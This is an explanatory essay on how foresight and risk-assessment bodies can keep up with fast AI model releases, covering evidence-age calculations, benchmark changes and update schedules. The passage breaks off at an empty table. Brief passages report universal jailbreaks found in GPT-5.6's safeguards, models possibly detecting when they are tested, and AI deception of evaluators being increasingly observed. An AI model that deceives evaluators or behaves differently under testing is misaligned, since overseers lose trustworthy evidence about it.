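# How foresight and risk-assessment bodies can keep pace with rapid AI releases

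## What assessment bodies do and why AI outpaces them

Governments and companies often have to make decisions about a technology before they understand it, so they turn to assessment bodies for help. Such a body may be a panel of scientists, a foresight unit inside a ministry or an institute that tests products. It may collect what researchers know, judge what could go wrong or sketch what might come next, and it gives the result to the people who decide. The work is slow partly on purpose. Experts read the research, argue about it and check one another's drafts, and readers trust the result because of this scrutiny.

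Artificial intelligence (AI) strains this arrangement. The companies that build the most capable AI models, the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT, now release new ones within weeks of each other, while a major study of those models can take a year or more.

### Three kinds of assessment

Foresight explores possible futures without claiming to know which one will happen. A typical example is *The closing window for AI governance*, which draws five themes from ten scenarios about AI's effects on society, all written by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. One theme is that calm futures are unlikely, because existing AI systems would disrupt labour markets and institutions once enough people used them, even without further breakthroughs. Foresight can support conclusions like this, which give no date or probability but do give reason to doubt policies that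 would work only in a calm future.

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, does this kind of work. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77*, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its public release in July 2026. Within hours it found "universal jailbreaks" (general-purpose tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that gave access to the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the release. An assessor who finds a hole in the safeguards still has to judge who would use it and what damage they could do.

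Evidence synthesis summarizes research that others have done. One example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which a writing team produced with advice from an expert panel.

In practice, assessment bodies combine scenarios, model tests and research syntheses, but these products go out of date at different speeds. A scenario about the next decade can remain useful through a dozen model releases. A test result concerns one version of one model, and a synthesis is only as current as the studies it draws on.

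### The study cycle

The study cycle is the time from choosing a question to publishing the answer, and then to the next edition. It starts with a mandate, in which someone with authority says what the body should study, for whom and with whose money. The body then recruits experts and, for an international panel, balances countries and disciplines and checks for conflicts of interest. The experts divide up the subject, read and draft. Outside reviewers comment and the drafters respond. At some point the body reaches its evidence cut-off, the date after which it admits no new evidence, because nobody can review a text that keeps changing. The members then approve the wording, and in some bodies the sponsoring governments do too. Finally, the body edits, translates and launches the report.

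Much of the time spent on an assessment can pass before the main drafting starts. The planning phase of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* ran from February to July 2025, taking up nearly half of the year before the report came out in February 2026.

The United Nations took longer. Its member states promised a scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, after negotiations between governments, and the panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (Onmanorama, 2026). The mandate took about eleven of those roughly 21 months, which left ten for recruiting forty experts and all the work that followed. Approval was also fairly light, because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) had full discretion over its text and its members affirmed broad agreement without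 having to endorse every point. A body whose sponsors review the wording line by line would probably take longer.

Later editions can skip the founding negotiations, but they still have to meet fixed dates. The UN wanted the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* in time for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It wants the next annual report for a second dialogue in May 2027, again a gap of about ten months.

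### The release cadence

Release cadence means how often developers put out new or updated models. Several came out while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was still in its planning phase. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, according to AI News Today's unofficial timeline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and revised it in May and June. The May version did worse than the March version on some of the tests in Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025), and the June version reversed those declines. Anyone assessing Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring therefore had to specify the version.

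Models also disappear. In February 2026, the month the safety report came out, OpenAI withdrew GPT-5 from ChatGPT. It had launched that model only the previous August. (Software developers could still reach it through OpenAI's programming interface.)

The UN panel's report came out during a busier period for model releases. Two days after the Geneva meeting ended, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public, and SpaceXAI and Meta released models the same week. The table covers the three leading developers from then to mid-November. Its dates for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, come from Anthropic's *Release notes*. Most of its dates for OpenAI come from two third-party lists, LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* and endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*.

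| Date in 2026 | Release | Days after the UN report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 (public launch) | 8 | Center for AI Safety |
| 1 September | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 62 | Anthropic |
| 3 September | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (limited at first) | 64 | LLM Reference |
| 29 September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Sol | 90 | endoflife.date |
| 26 October | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra | 117 | endoflife.date |
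| 17 November | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 139 | endoflife.date |
| 18 November | Google: Gemini 4 Neon | 140 | Artificial Analysis |

The table omits many releases. OpenAI released eight models between 29 September and 19 November, including image, voice and cybersecurity models. Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth release in seven weeks.

The number of releases overstates how much the models change, though. In early September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google had still not released its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which its chief executive had promised for June. The four models it did release belonged to a line designed for speed and low cost. Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on a widely used index of model ability, against 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to a Google slide described by the software developer Simon Willison. A body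 that reopened its conclusions for every launch would waste most of its effort.

### How much changes between editions

One common way researchers measure AI progress is with benchmarks, which are standardised tests with fixed questions or tasks and a set marking method, so that different models' scores are comparable. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. It also reports that the top score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Those intervals are not much longer than one study cycle.

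Once the leading models all score close to full marks on a benchmark, it is saturated and can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. The people who run benchmarks therefore struggle to keep up with new models, as assessment bodies do. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, had held back changes to its index to keep it stable through a run of major launches. On 4 September it released an interim version anyway, because the leading models were advancing so quickly and the next full version was not ready.

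The other measure, the time horizon, has no maximum score in principle. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. A model with a time horizon of two hours at 50% reliability succeeds on about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours. One study that the UN panel cites found that the time horizon for certain software tasks had been doubling every four to seven months, which means it would grow roughly three- to eightfold over a twelve-month study cycle. The range is wide and the tasks are all software, so the figure does not show how fast AI in general is improving. But even at the low end, a correct description of what AI can do in programming will be badly wrong a year later.

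### The dilemma of control and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowing about them and being able to change the technology, and that the two seldom coincide. In the early years, when change is easy, too little is known to justify it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma, and Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) quotes the original passage in full. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could have predicted air pollution on a modern scale or the problems with leaded petrol. Today the damage is obvious, but change is hard. Technologies come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering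 many, and, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds, groups form that have an interest in keeping the technology.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake shows up quickly, does little damage and costs little to undo. He also recommended other strategies, such as keeping several technical options open, but he did not believe that better prediction would resolve the dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his argument.

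Croy found a gap in Collingridge's argument. Being able to correct a decision costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. In 1908, for example, nobody could have put a price on monitoring for air pollution. Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. Most technologies lie somewhere between the stage at which nobody can predict anything and the stage at which knowledge arrives too late, and people can investigate how much is predictable in a given case. This seems right, and it gives assessment bodies a job, since at either extreme a panel could only guess or describe what had already happened.

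Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes the pacing problem in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as the situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book he edited with Allenby and Herkert, Marchant attributes the problem to legislators writing laws as if the world will not change, and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower.

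Marchant's example of the first cause is American air-quality law. In 1990 Congress tied a schedule of duties for polluted areas to the ozone standard then in force, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard regularly. The agency tightened the standard in 1997, and the schedule no longer made sense. Marchant's remedies include expiry dates for laws, compulsory periodic reviews and management that adjusts to feedback. For AI, his *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* favors guidelines and standards without legal force, which it defends as a bad option but better than the others. The European Union chose binding law instead, and its AI Act took more than three years to pass.

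Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma as, in a sense, restatements of the same idea. The difference matters to someone running an assessment body, because more staff or a shorter approval procedure can ease a pacing problem, but neither helps when the effects have not happened yet.

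*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rushing to govern new technology sacrifices law's durability and its equal application to everyone, and that this is a greater danger than the technology. Rushed assessments could also lose durability, and a legislature can do little with findings that change every week.

### The evidence dilemma

In its July 2026 report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI groups these worries under the term "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before they take consequential decisions, but evidence lags behind the pace of AI development, so "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late" to act. Acting earlier means relying on weak evidence.

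The panel attributes part of the lag to problems with measurement. Companies design most of the methods used to test their own models' safety, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. A model may have memorised the published answers to a test during training, and some models may be able to detect when they are being tested. So waiting does not reliably bring better evidence. This is worse than the situation Collingridge described, because he could assume that the harms of a mature technology would be plain to see. When developers replace a model within months, good evidence about it may arrive after most people have stopped using it.

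The panel still calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It points to tests that researchers keep updating and to monitoring how systems behave after release, but few organisations have so far spent the money that either requires. People would still need to read, argue and check, and most of the time this takes is needed however fast AI changes. Anyone who runs or has to judge an assessment body therefore needs to know what it should do differently when AI changes before it publishes.

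## Measuring how out of date an assessment is

Evidence age measures how stale a report is when someone uses it. It is the time from the evidence cut-off to the moment of use. It depends on the lag from the cut-off to publication, L, and the interval between editions, T.

### The basic calculation

If a report's evidence is L months old on publication day and the next edition comes out T months later, the evidence is L + T months old when it is replaced. If people use the report evenly throughout that interval, the mean evidence age is halfway between those two values, or L + T/2. The evidence in an annual report with a three-month lag is therefore between 3 and 15 months old while the report is current, and 9 months old on average.

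How much an assessment's age matters depends on how fast its subject changes. If a quantity doubles every D months, it will have grown by a factor of 2^(A/D) when the assessment is A months old. For AI's time horizon on certain software tasks, D is four to seven months, the range that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites. The annual report's assessment is nine months old when the average reader opens it, so the time horizon will have grown by a factor of about 2.4 (2^(9/7)) to 4.8 (2^(9/4)). The table repeats the calculation for other schedules.

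| Schedule | Lag (L) | Mean evidence age | Growth at the mean | Maximum evidence age | Growth at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 3 months | 9 months | 2.4 to 4.8 times | 15 months | 4.4 to 13.5 times |
| Annual | 1 month | 7 months | 2.0 to 3.4 times | 13 months | 3.6 to 9.5 times |
| Quarterly | 3 months | 4.5 months | 1.6 to 2.2 times | 6 months | 1.8 to 2.8 times |
| Quarterly | 1 month | 2.5 months | 1.3 to 1.5 times | 4 months | 1.5 to 2.0 times |
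| Monthly | 3 months | 3.5 months | 1.4 to 1.8 times | 4 months | 1.5 to 2.0 times |

The mean evidence age cannot fall below the drafting and review lag, L, however often a body publishes. Evidence in a monthly bulletin with a three-month lag is older on average than evidence in a quarterly one with a one-month lag, despite three times as many editions. Shortening drafting and review by a month lowers the mean age by a month, twice as much as shortening the interval between editions by a month. A body that wants fresher reports should therefore look for time to save in drafting and review before it commits to publishing more often.

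The formula is approximate because people do not use reports evenly over time. Many probably read a report in its first weeks, which lowers the average age, but others keep citing an edition after the next one comes out. Growth also compounds, so the last readers before a new edition are much further behind than the first. Averaged over all readers of the annual report in the top row, growth is 2.6 to 5.7 times, slightly more than growth at the average age.

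### A real report

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was finished on 5 December 2024 and came out in January 2025, so L was less than two months. Even in that time, OpenAI announced o3, a model that outperformed many human experts on some tests. The chair had to add a note advising readers to bear in mind, when reading the risk assessments, that AI had become more capable since they were written.

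The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, followed in February 2026. By then the first edition's evidence was 14 months old, long enough for the time horizon to have grown by a factor of 4 to 11.

By that point, readers also had a newer, shorter Key Update from the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and his team. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) dates it to 15 October 2025. How much an extra edition helps depends on when it appears, because long gaps count for more than short ones. With a lag of L and gaps of T₁, T₂ and so on between editions, the mean evidence age is L + (T₁² + T₂² + …) / [2(T₁ + T₂ + …)]. For a twelve-month cycle with a two-month lag, the mean is 8 months without an update, 5.75 months with an update nine months in, roughly when this one came, and 5 months with an update at the halfway point.

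The Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), also offers a check on D. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that the time horizon rose from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. In an accompanying article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl put the rise at about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. The starting points differ because they belong to different dates, and both series work out at a doubling about every 4.4 months.

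The doubling time, D, can also change. A chart in the UN panel's report, based on data from METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, shows it falling from 6.6 months to 4.6 months after October 2024. Someone still using the older rate would estimate that the time horizon grows by a factor of 2.6 in nine months, when at the newer rate it grows by a factor of 3.9.

### Where the formula does not apply

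Many findings have no doubling time. A benchmark score cannot go above 100%, so a score of 45% can double only once and a score of 88% cannot double. For scores near the top, the share of wrong answers is a better measure to track. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Bengio and colleagues report a rise from about 75% to 85% during 2025, and the UN panel puts the best models at around 95% in 2026. Both gains are about ten points, but the first removed about two-fifths of the errors and the second removed about two-thirds of the rest.

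Other findings concern institutions or the economy and change on a different schedule from model releases. For example, developers control most of the safety data about their own models, and that is still true after three releases. A body could reasonably update its facts about model performance frequently and leave findings like this one for the annual report.

A higher benchmark score doesn't always change an assessment's conclusion either. In their October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best models solved over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software engineering tasks, up from about 40% in late 2024. But in realistic customer-service simulations, the best AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) completed fewer than 40% of the tasks. They therefore kept their warning about the gap between benchmark performance and usefulness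 at work.

### Comparing scores across reports

The most direct way to see how far a report has fallen behind is to compare its figures with those in a later one. The table compares figures from the article that accompanied the October 2025 Key Update with those from the UN panel's July 2026 report.

| Benchmark | Bengio and colleagues, October 2025 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 5% at the start of 2025, about 25% by October | from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
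| GPQA Diamond | about 75% in December 2024, 85% by October 2025 | 36% in 2023, around 95% in 2026 |
| FrontierMath | about 10% at the start of 2025, about 25% by October | 19% in January 2025, 88% in 2026 |

The newer figures are all higher, as one would expect after eight and a half months. The starting values for FrontierMath are more puzzling, because both columns give the best score at the beginning of 2025, yet one is nearly twice the other.

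The likely reason is that the test changed. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, first estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. On 11 May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. It released a second version on 12 June. The changelog on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. It also includes Epoch's statement that it had added new scores for a selection of notable models.

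The UN panel's report came out 19 days after the corrected version. Its 88% almost certainly comes from that version, because a model could hardly score 88% on a test with fatal errors in a third of its questions. The 19% probably does too. Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician, wrote that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 11% when Epoch tested it on the original version. The panel's chart covers Tiers 1 to 3, the main part of the benchmark, in which 128 of the original 300 problems were faulty. A score of 11% on 300 problems is 33 right answers. If all 33 were among the 172 sound problems, o3-mini solved 19% of those, which matches the panel's figure.

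The method is too rough to expect so close a match, since some faulty problems may still have earned marks. If only the third with fatal errors were impossible to score on, the result would be between 16% and 17%. The panel's chart does not name the version either, so this explanation is an inference, but the correction is about the right size to account for the gap.

The correction also changes the comparison between the two columns because, by the same arithmetic, the October 2025 figure of 25% would be about 44% on the corrected test. A reader who compared the two reports directly would see a rise from 25% to 88%, which overstates the improvement by almost 20 points.

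OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini added another possible starting value. Glazer pointed out that each announcement gave two very different scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more, and that Epoch did not know how OpenAI had obtained the higher ones. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that Epoch's own results for o3, published in April 2025, were worse than OpenAI's original figure. Anyone who had taken 25% as the January 2025 level would have concluded by October that AI had made no progress on the test.

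The two starting values for Humanity's Last Exam, 5% and 8%, also differ. The gap is unexplained but small enough to ignore. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, which found that about 30% of the test's chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong.

### How long conclusions last

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for much longer, because doctors rely on systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question by a stated search method. In 2007 Kaveh Shojania and colleagues studied how long such reviews stay up to date. They took 100 reviews of medical treatments and searched later research for the first sign that each one needed an update. A sign could be a new result that changed whether an effect was statistically significant, a change of at least half in the size of the effect, or important news about harms. They used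 survival analysis, the statistical method that shows how long patients live after a diagnosis. It suits this task because it can include reviews that are still up to date when the study ends, counting them as having lasted at least that long.

The median review went 5.5 years before showing signs of being outdated. *PROTOCOL*, a published plan for a study of delays in social-science reviews, cites Shojania's finding that 7% of the reviews showed such signs on the day they came out, and 11% did within two years of the end of their literature search. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* gives a median survival of just under three years for reviews in fields where researchers publish a lot.

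Later studies have followed up parts of this work. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* describes a programme that checked 24 reviews between June 2011 and November 2012. A backlog had built up, and the reviewers' last searches were 11 to 62 months old by the time of the check. In *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Identifying Out-of-Date Systematic Reviews*, Pattanittum, Laopaiboon and colleagues (2012) took the data as they stood three years earlier and tested whether each of five statistical methods would have indicated the need for an update, given the evidence that followed. An AI assessment body could run the same kind of test on its own old editions.

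A review that shows signs of needing an update may still reach the same conclusions once it is updated. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, a paper on reviews of pregnancy and childbirth care, cites earlier studies in which only 3% to 9% of updates to reviews by Cochrane, an international health-review network, changed the results and conclusions. It warns that frequent updates may waste resources. The percentage would probably be higher if reviewers updated only where they had reason to expect a change, but these low figures suggest that a body that updates everything on a timetable will spend most of its effort confirming what it has already written.

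The formula shows why update schedules that work in medicine fail for AI performance. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 reviews and found a median of 8 months from last search to publication. With Cochrane's policy of updating every two years, the mean evidence age is 20 months. That is less than a third of the median survival that Shojania found, so most readers would get a sound review. Over the same 20 months, AI's time horizon on software tasks would grow by a factor of 7 to 32.

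Bodies also miss their own schedules. *The global stock of research evidence relevant to health systems policymaking* found that only 153 of 501 Cochrane reviews were up to date within the recommended two years. An outsider can measure such delays from publication records alone. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* by calculating the intervals between the protocol, the review and its updates.

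### A short audit

Anyone can run the following audit on a report in an afternoon.

1. Look for the evidence cut-off. Of the 300 reviews in *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?*, 90% gave the date of the search in the full text but only 47% gave it in the abstract. If there is no date, use the newest source in the reference list as a rough substitute. The UN panel's list includes a web page from May 2026, so the panel was still taking in evidence within about two months of publication.
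2. Work out the lag, and then the evidence age today. Use the actual dates, since the next edition may be late.
3. Pick ten or so of the report's main factual findings and look up the latest figure for each, on the same version of the same test. Decide beforehand how big a change counts as overtaking the old figure. Shojania's threshold of one half is a reasonable start, applied to the error rate where scores are near the top. Record the share overtaken.
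4. List the report's main conclusions and count how many a careful author would now write differently. Keep this number separate from the previous one, because a report can do badly on its figures and well on its conclusions.

For example, in the October 2025 Key Update, Bengio and colleagues give a score of 26% on Humanity's Last Exam and date it to August 2025, so the figure was about two months old at publication. The UN panel's report gives 45%, more than one and a half times as high, so the earlier figure counts as overtaken.

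The update's five highlighted conclusions held up better. Like the update, the UN panel credits new training techniques for much of the progress and still finds AI unreliable in places. The update found limited overall effects on jobs. The panel cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young American workers in exposed occupations and almost no effect in Denmark, and draws no clear conclusion. A fourth highlight was that developers had added safeguards to their strongest models, and the panel reports that some now restrict the release of such models. The clearest change is in the evidence that AI systems mislead their evaluators. In October 2025 it came mainly from laboratories, but by July 2026 the panel described deception by AI as "increasingly observed in practice".

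On this reading, one conclusion in five had changed and another had moved further in the same direction. Another reader might count differently. The comparison is also likely to be lenient, because Bengio chaired the first document and co-chairs the panel that wrote the second. An auditor should use later work by other people where it exists.

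## Deciding which questions need fast answers

A body can sort its questions by how fast the answer changes and how soon someone has to make a decision that depends on it. If it tried to answer every question quickly, it would run short of staff, and many of its answers would hardly have changed since it last gave them.

### The two scales

The first scale measures an answer's shelf life, which is how long the answer takes to change enough to matter. The body has to choose how much change is enough. With Shojania's threshold of a 50% change, a quantity that doubles every D months has a shelf life of D × log₂(1.5) months, or about 0.58D. For AI's time horizon on software tasks, that is about two to four months.

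The second scale is the time until the next decision. A finance ministry that sets its budget once a year can use a new answer only once a year, while a security team deciding whether to let staff use a new model may need an answer today.

A body gains little by updating an answer more often than the answer changes or more often than decisions depend on it. If an answer changes every month but the decision is annual, one update just before the decision is enough. If decisions come up every week but the answer holds for five years, the body can write one good answer and keep it ready. In either case, drafting and review must take less time than the answer stays valid, or it will be out of date when it is published. Where that is impossible, the body should test the models directly or publish the data without a full study.

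The table applies this to eight questions. The frequencies are judgements, and a body with different clients might reasonably choose others.

| Question | How fast the answer changes | When a decision depends on it | Suggested frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the newest model do in a cyberattack? | Months | Within days of a release | A test at each major release, a summary every quarter |
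| Do a released model's safeguards hold? | Days to weeks | At once | Continuous testing |
| How open are developers about their models? | About a year | When legislators draft disclosure rules | Yearly |
| Who owns the computing power? | One to two years | When governments revise export controls or review mergers | Yearly, with a brief after a large deal or rule change |
| How many businesses use AI? | About a year | Annual budgets | Yearly, with the same survey question |
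| Is AI costing young people jobs? | About two years | Annual budgets and education planning | Yearly, with data published in between |
| Could drug trials keep up with faster drug discovery? | Several years | When regulators reform trials | Every three to five years |
| Which institutions would respond to a serious incident? | Years, with sudden changes | Possibly tomorrow | One full study, checked every six months and after any reorganisation |

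Cyber capability needs frequent tests because it has changed so quickly. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual survey of the field, reports that AI agents solved 93% of cybersecurity problems, up from 15% in 2024. The failure rate fell from 85% to 7%, so it halved roughly every three to eight months, depending on when in each year the tests took place. Safeguards can change even faster. OpenAI says it repaired GPT-5.6's safeguards between the UK AI Security Institute's test and the public launch.

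Ownership of computing power changes more slowly, partly because data centres take so long to build. Private investment is a rough guide to who will own it in a few years. The background material to the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) scenarios puts private AI investment in 2023 at €59.1 billion in the United States and €6.9 billion in China, as converted by CFG. For 2025, Lynch gives $285.9 billion and $12.4 billion. The United States remained ahead of China, although the amounts changed a great deal. Lynch warns that private investment understates China's spending, because the Chinese government also invests through state funds. Outsiders can check some of this between editions using satellite images, which show where the major data centres are but, as CFG points out, cannot show what a company is training inside.

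For tracking business use of AI, using the same survey each time matters more than getting results quickly. CFG cites figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, showing that the share of enterprises using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in early 2024. It also cites a survey by the consultancy Strand Partners that put the 2023 share at 33%. The gap between the two surveys is much larger than the change either is likely to show in a year, so a body that switched between them could report a large rise or fall that didn't happen.

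The incident question is easy to neglect because its answer seldom changes. But someone will need the answer in the first hours of an emergency, when nobody has time to find out which ministry has the legal power to act. Checking names, powers and telephone numbers twice a year takes very little work.

### Employment: evidence that builds over years

Publishing more often would do little to show whether AI is reducing employment among young people. The best-known American evidence comes from the monthly records of ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses them to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development, with people of the same age in less exposed ones. In the November 2025 version, employment in the exposed group had fallen 16% relative to the other,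 after controlling for shocks to individual firms. In the August 2026 revision, with data to June, the gap was 19%. The paper finds no economy-wide loss of jobs and attributes the gap mainly to firms hiring fewer young people, with little contribution from layoffs and resignations.

The two headline figures use different measures. 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, gives like-for-like figures for the employment gap of 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. At that pace of four percentage points in eleven months, the gap would take about 21 months to grow by half from its July 2025 level. AI's time horizon on software tasks would have grown three- to sevenfold between July 2025 and June 2026. A monthly bulletin on the employment gap would have reported an average rise of about a third of a percentage point over the same period.

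Researchers most need to establish the cause, and more frequent figures do not reveal it. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their results descriptive. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. After they improved their data processing, the estimates that control for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of statistical model. The 16% in the earlier version was an estimate of this kind.

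French data show a similar pattern. In the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms.

Official bodies in Canada have drawn different conclusions. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the recovery from the pandemic, population change, trade tensions with the United States or some mixture. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*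 cites another Statistics Canada finding that almost 90% of firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that a later Statistics Canada study, in November, again found little sign that AI was responsible for that decline.

Researchers at the Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, although workers there were no more likely to lose or leave their jobs. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reports that the estimated gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. The researchers described this as an early signal and did not attribute it to AI alone.

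*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used American survey data from June to August 2026 and was published that September, which is about as fast as research of this kind allows. It found that unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees, even counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This does not necessarily contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who fails to find a programming job and takes one in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures but is missing from the exposed occupations in the ADP data.

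An annual synthesis suits this evidence, preferably in the autumn, once the summer figures for new graduates are available. Between editions, the body can refer readers to live data, such as the public AI Economic Indicators that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors maintain. A faster verdict risks being too confident. In April 2026, Lynch wrote that AI's disruption of the workforce had "moved from prediction to reality". The French, Canadian and graduate studies that followed probably support a more cautious claim, that hiring of young people has weakened in occupations exposed to AI in some countries and that AI is one possible cause.

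### Whether capability or adoption sets the pace

The number of questions that belong on a slow schedule depends partly on an unresolved dispute about what limits the speed of AI's effects. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that human and organisational change will limit it more than progress in capabilities will. In one of the paper's examples, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients will still wait for clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. The paper calls on researchers to also study whether trials could be made faster. A good study of that question would remain useful through dozens of model releases.

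The argument develops an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argued that in safety-critical fields, adoption of AI lags decades behind its invention. If they are right, an assessment body can study many of AI's effects at the pace at which institutions adopt it.

The UN's scientific panel, in its discussion of the "evidence dilemma", and the *International AI Safety Report* put more weight on AI capabilities advancing faster than governance. The Centre for Future Generations takes a similar view and adds a reason to expect the gap to widen. AI developers already use their models to debug code and design experiments, and if this speeds up their research enough, rules could be obsolete within months of taking effect.

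Both camps expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their own tests of AI agents regularly as new models come out. The camps disagree about how soon a new capability changes anything outside the laboratory.

Cyberattacks are a hard case for the adoption argument. The jump from 15% to 93% took about two years at most, less time than the EU needed to pass its AI Act. Kapoor and colleagues can explain the speed, since they say AI has progressed rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify but lags on open-ended ones. It is usually easy to verify whether an agent has broken into a system.

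Organisations adopt AI slowly because they have to buy it, train staff, satisfy regulators and accept liability. A small criminal group faces few of these obstacles and can use a new model on the day it comes out, while the hospitals and town councils it attacks face all of them when they try to improve their defences. Slow adoption would delay AI's benefits in medicine, but in cybersecurity it also leaves victims exposed for longer.

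The capability argument also has a weakness here, because a score on test problems does not measure how many attacks succeed. Real attackers have to choose targets, avoid detection and turn access into money, and a better model may not help equally with each step. Kapoor and colleagues' main remedy, making society more resilient, is also sound for cyberattacks, and a body can assess resilience only by studying organisations that change slowly.

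For each question, a body can ask who would have to change before the effect occurred. The schedule should follow model releases if a few people could act on a new capability without anyone's permission, and the pace of reorganisation if thousands of employers or hospitals would have to reorganise first. Many subjects need both schedules. For example, a body might test models' hacking abilities at every major release and survey once a year how long public bodies take to install security fixes.

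### Policies that work in many futures

Scenarios remain useful after particular AI models are replaced because they describe conditions that many models could bring about. Robust decision-making uses scenarios to choose policies. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed it for problems where experts cannot agree on the probabilities. Analysts calculate how each candidate policy would perform in many possible futures. They look for the conditions in which a policy fails, amend the policy and repeat the calculation. They aim to find a policy that does tolerably well across the range of futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

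One common measure is regret, which is a policy's cost in a given future minus the cost of the best policy for that future. The example below uses invented costs for a government worried about young people's jobs and shows regret in brackets.

| Policy | Employment gap closes | Gap stays near 19% | Gap doubles | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
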